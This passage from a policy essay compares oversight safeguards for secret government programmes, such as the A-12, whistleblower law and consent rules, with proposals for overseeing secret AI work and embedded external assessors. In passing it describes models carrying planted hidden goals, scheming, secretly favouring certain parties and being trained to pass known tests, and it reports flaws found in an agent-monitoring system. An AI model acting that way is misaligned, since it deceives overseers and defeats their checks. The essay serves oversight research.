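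Some cost reviewers saw the overrun coming despite the programme's secrecy. An inquiry by Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, found that the programme's own cost data had shown signs of serious trouble, and that its managers had preferred the most optimistic forecasts. An analyst on the Pentagon's central acquisition staff had also predicted a large overrun before Cheney spoke to Congress, but the warning did not reach Cheney. Beach blamed an "abiding cultural problem" in which officers expected to suffer for reporting bad news, and he did not think it was unique to the Navy.

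An unclassified project of the same period supports Beach. McDonnell Douglas was also building the C-17 transport plane under a fixed-price contract, and it too ran more than $1 billion over. In 1993 the Pentagon dismissed the Air Force general in charge after inspectors found that officials had helped the company through its financial trouble. This kind of failure can therefore happen without access limits, but the limits on the A-12 probably made it easier. When a superior holds back an analyst's warning about an open programme, the analyst can find a colleague, an auditor or a committee aide to take it further. Most of those people had no clearance for the A-12.

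Compartmentation may have done more damage between programmes. The two companies argued in court that the government had withheld what the Air Force had learned about stealth from the F-117 and B-2, and that with this knowledge they would have foreseen how heavy and costly the A-12 would be. The courts could not decide whether this was true, because the evidence was a state secret. In 2011 the Supreme Court left that part of the dispute unresolved, and the parties settled in 2014, 23 years after the cancellation.

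### People who can object

One of two safeguards for staff who might otherwise pick up a programme's habits is a separate reporting line, which gives them a boss the programme cannot overrule. This has worked well in the cases already described. Naval Reactors kept its standards under pressure from the fleet, and the FBI's agents stayed out of harsh interrogations at Guantánamo. In both cases, the separate superior also had stricter rules. Reporting separately to someone who shares the programme's goals would add little protection.

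Protected disclosure gives staff who have no such superior a lawful way to complain. Under a 1998 law, intelligence employees can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. A 2012 presidential directive banned retaliation, including revoking a security clearance, which can end a career. Congress put the main protections into law in 2014 and extended them to intelligence contractors in 2018.

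The best-known complaint under the 1998 law shows how much the law depends on officials to pass complaints on. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general judged the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence did not forward it within the required seven days, because the Justice Department advised that it fell outside the law. The inspector general told the committees on 9 September that a complaint existed, and they received it on 25 September, after the dispute had become public. The President dismissed the inspector general the following April. This complaint concerned the President's conduct. If it had concerned a secret programme, the programme's defenders could have argued that the committees had no need to know.

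Fear of reprisal is harder to remove. Thomas Drake, a National Security Agency official, helped the Pentagon's inspectors examine a wasteful surveillance project in the early 2000s and later spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, then dropped the serious charges in 2011. He had broken rules by talking to the press, so his case is not a simple example of punishment for using official channels, though his colleagues may have seen it that way.

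### Testing whatever leaves the programme

A tool that leaves an exempt programme may have skipped tests that an ordinary project would face, so the host should treat it as new and test it in full. The tool should also come with a written record of the conditions on its use. The interrogators who learned waterboarding from instructors in 2002 did not learn of the Navy's 20-second limit, which they could have read in such a record.

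This safeguard is harder to apply to AI models, because testing a finished model can miss what it learned in training. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Only auditors with the model's weights and training data succeeded, and a team that could only question the model failed, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that outsiders should assess the whole training run, including intermediate versions of the model and the developer's response to warning signs. If a company trained a model on secret documents and later wanted to use it elsewhere, testers without clearance would be in the same position as the team that failed.

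Full testing can also miss problems that appear only in long use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, during which staff saw failures that the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, used what it had learned to build new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. This safeguard worked because OpenAI could notice the fault and withdraw the model, so anyone who receives a tool from an exempt programme needs a way to return it.

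### Keeping a rule in force under secrecy

A host can also refuse to waive its most important rule for secret work. In March 1997, after the inquiry into the government's radiation experiments, President Clinton issued a memorandum that required consent for all classified research on people, although review boards could still sometimes waive consent for open research.

The memorandum set several requirements for classified projects that did not apply to open ones. Researchers had to tell subjects that the project was classified and, with narrow exceptions, which agency was paying for it. Each review board needed a member from outside the government with the right clearance. A board member who disagreed with an approval could appeal to the head of the agency and then to the White House science office. The memorandum applied stricter rules to secret research, whereas the CIA had applied looser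 ones to MKULTRA.

Agencies carried out Clinton's 1997 memorandum only in part. Clinton told them to write its terms into their common regulation on human research, and barred any agency that had not done so within a year from conducting classified human research. The agencies appear never to have issued that joint rule. The Pentagon put most of the terms, including the ban on waiving consent, into its own instruction, but not until the 2011 version, 14 years after the memorandum. The result is still better than that of the Pentagon's 1953 consent rule, because anyone can read the instruction.

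The rule also covers only what an agency regards as research. In 2010 Physicians for Human Rights, a campaigning group, argued that CIA medical staff had in effect experimented on prisoners by recording their reactions to waterboarding and adjusting the technique. The CIA denied it. No court or independent board has ruled on the question, and the memorandum gives no outsider the power to do so. The Army avoided the 1953 rule in the same way with Operation TOP HAT, by calling it a field exercise.

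### Proposals for AI

Most proposals for secret AI work borrow from these older controls. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government takes direct control of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. She proposes seven features, which draw on interviews with specialists:

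- rules for passing warnings upwards, with a channel for dissent
- protocols for pausing the work
- a board of technical experts with binding authority
- internal audit, and a risk team separate from the people managing the risks
- a division that plans for crises with other countries
- a project to develop ways of verifying international agreements
- a plan that limits how far AI systems may automate the research

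Her scheme for warnings is the most detailed. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. The threshold for reporting would be well below the threshold for stopping. For emergencies she points to CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time such news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.

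CRITIC carried news about foreign threats, which its senders had good reason to report. A team would have less reason to report that its own model is dangerous, which would put it in a position closer to that of the A-12's managers. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed dissent channel would deal with this better, because it would have to resolve complaints, not just record them, and a representative would speak for dissenters to keep them anonymous. Anonymity would be hard to protect in a compartment of ten people, where everyone could guess who had complained. She also wants Congress to give the board its powers by law, which would make it harder for a project's leaders to suspend them.

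Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that companies test a model for scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals, before their own staff use it. It also recommends that they set rules on who may use the model and for what, and create one body to decide on internal use and another to supervise it day to day. Selected outsiders, including government agencies, would receive documents about the model's abilities before internal use began. Apollo found that regulation in nuclear power, aviation, chemistry and biology already covers dangerous products before they are sold. Delaney and Acharya's *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) adds that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, could begin its voluntary tests earlier in a model's development, and that key company staff might need security clearances.

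Government testers also have a conflict of interest. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that every public body now able to test the strongest models belongs to the executive branch, which also buys from the companies and regulates them. These testers have good reason to look for a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign state, but less reason to look for one that favours the officials they work for. The foundation wants Congress to give the job to GAO or a new body outside presidential control, with legal authority to test models used in government.

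This is a good answer to the conflict, but GAO's record suggests two conditions. The law would have to explicitly give the testers access to intelligence agencies, since GAO has struggled to get it for decades. The testers would also have to come from outside, hold the security clearance to examine classified work, and be able to inspect weights and training data.

### Assessors inside the companies

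Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit outside assessors for longer periods in the autumn of 2026, after shorter trials earlier that year. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes a month in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access to their most capable internal models. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, each placed one researcher at OpenAI for three weeks. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found flaws in OpenAI's system for monitoring agents, and that OpenAI says it has fixed them in the safeguards it actually uses. OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. The researchers had no right to reveal what OpenAI had redacted.

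In September the heads of both companies promised assessors access like an employee's. The two arrangements that followed differ a good deal.

| | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | An agreed scope, covering training, tests and internal use |
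| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI considers unworkable to share for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; for others, Apollo must involve OpenAI |
| Publishing | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Redactions, whose effect Apollo can explain; claims based on staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |

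Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what the company and its evaluators know about its systems. METR's terms are unusual even at Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow studies and need permission to publish.

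The best evidence that such access is useful comes from METR's work at Anthropic before and alongside this arrangement. For about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it read both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public report understated how much the work was accelerating, which outsiders could not have known without seeing the private evidence.

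The same work shows a drawback of redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions, saying that the details could help others go faster. Readers know how much is missing, but they have to trust METR.

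OpenAI's terms have drawn more criticism. Its assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and their scopes are narrow, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer, that this was the company's largest run of its kind, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither has named a request that OpenAI refused, as Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes, so it is unclear how firm the limit is. Apollo did at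 least secure the right to say publicly what it was unable to assess, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR and Redwood had no equivalent right to disclose redactions that summer.

The most important gap concerning spillover is that none of OpenAI's four engagements checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Assessors who study a model's behaviour may not notice that a team has stopped filing test reports. Talking to staff would be the natural way to find out, but thezvi thinks employees may be wary because OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information with an outside safety project. Whether the dismissals were justified is disputed, but they could deter people either way.

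The way evaluators are funded is another weakness. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is one of Anthropic's evaluators, and that Anthropic admits pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes donations and no fees, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Both companies choose their own assessors and could presumably decline to renew an arrangement. They have signed a White House accord that commits them to outside assessment, but no federal law requires it.

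### More readers, more leaks?

The usual objection to all these safeguards is that each additional reader could leak and each review takes time. Additional readers do raise the risk of a leak, but how much they add to the existing risk depends on how many people already know. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a given year. Adding six reviewers to a 200-person programme raises the yearly chance of a leak from about 18.1% to 18.6%. Adding them to a five-person programme more than doubles it, from 0.5% to 1.1%. The objection about leaks is therefore strong for a tiny operation but weak for a large weapons project or an AI company with thousands of staff.

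Overseers have leaked information, as in 1976, when somebody gave the press a House committee's secret report on the CIA. But the most damaging known leaks of recent decades came from people who worked inside the secret system, such as Snowden and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent whose job included catching spies and who spied for Moscow for about 20 years.

AI companies worry that assessors will carry secrets to rivals, because an assessor may work at one laboratory this year and another the next. A company's training methods may be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence of a model's risk. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that companies have discussed having staff watch assessors at work and barring them from serving two laboratories at once. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic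 withholds its model architecture and that METR's team there cannot share its work even with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects. These measures reduce leaks but can weaken assessments, because staff may be less willing to talk while a colleague is watching, and an isolated team cannot ask its colleagues for a second opinion.

A technical remedy might avoid part of this trade-off. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptography and special hardware that would let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Evaluators need secrecy too, because a company that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them. These methods would suit fixed tests better than open-ended inquiry, where an assessor needs to read documents and follow up on anything odd.

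Delay is a real drawback of review when reviewers arrive only after a team has finished and wants to move on, but it is smaller when they work alongside the team. The METR and Redwood review took three weeks and ran while OpenAI was still expanding the system under review. For secret weapons, the 30 days' notice under section 119 is short compared with the years that a programme lasts. Skipping a review can waste far more time than it saves, as with the A-12, which was cancelled after three years and never flew.

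Taken together, the evidence for the safeguards is uneven, and much of it comes from cases in which they failed.

| Safeguard | Route it blocks | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on classifying to hide wrongdoing | Concealment that becomes routine | Weak: hardly anyone seems to face punishment | Motive is hard to prove |
| Written charter | Other work or offices borrowing the exemption; envy | Mixed: MKULTRA outgrew its limit | Needs an outside check |
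| Expiry and renewal | An exemption that becomes permanent | Mixed: phone-record renewals missed breaches until 2009, but the 2015 expiry forced reform | Renewers may rely on the programme's own account |
| Reports to Congress under section 119 | Overseers who lose sight of the work | Moderate for full committees, weak for waived programmes | A few leaders cannot evaluate alone |
| Inspectors general and auditors | Overseers who come to expect less | Moderate: they often find abuse | Cannot force a stop; GAO has limited access to intelligence |
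| Separate reporting line | Managers who press staff to copy a practice | Fairly strong, from few cases | Depends on the other superior's standards |
| Protected disclosure | Staff who learn to keep quiet | Mixed: the 2019 complaint got through late | Fear of reprisal; small teams expose the complainant |
| Full testing on exit | Reused tools and models | Little direct evidence | Tests can miss hidden or slow faults |
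| Consent that secrecy cannot waive | Rules that survive only on paper | Partial: the Pentagon adopted it, but no joint rule seems to exist | Agencies decide what counts as research |
| Dissent channels and expert boards for AI | Warnings that never reach leaders | None yet for a secret AI project | Leaders may control the board or guess who dissented |
| Embedded assessors | Drift in a company's own testing | Promising: METR corrected a public report | The company sets access and can redact; few check compliance with its own rules |
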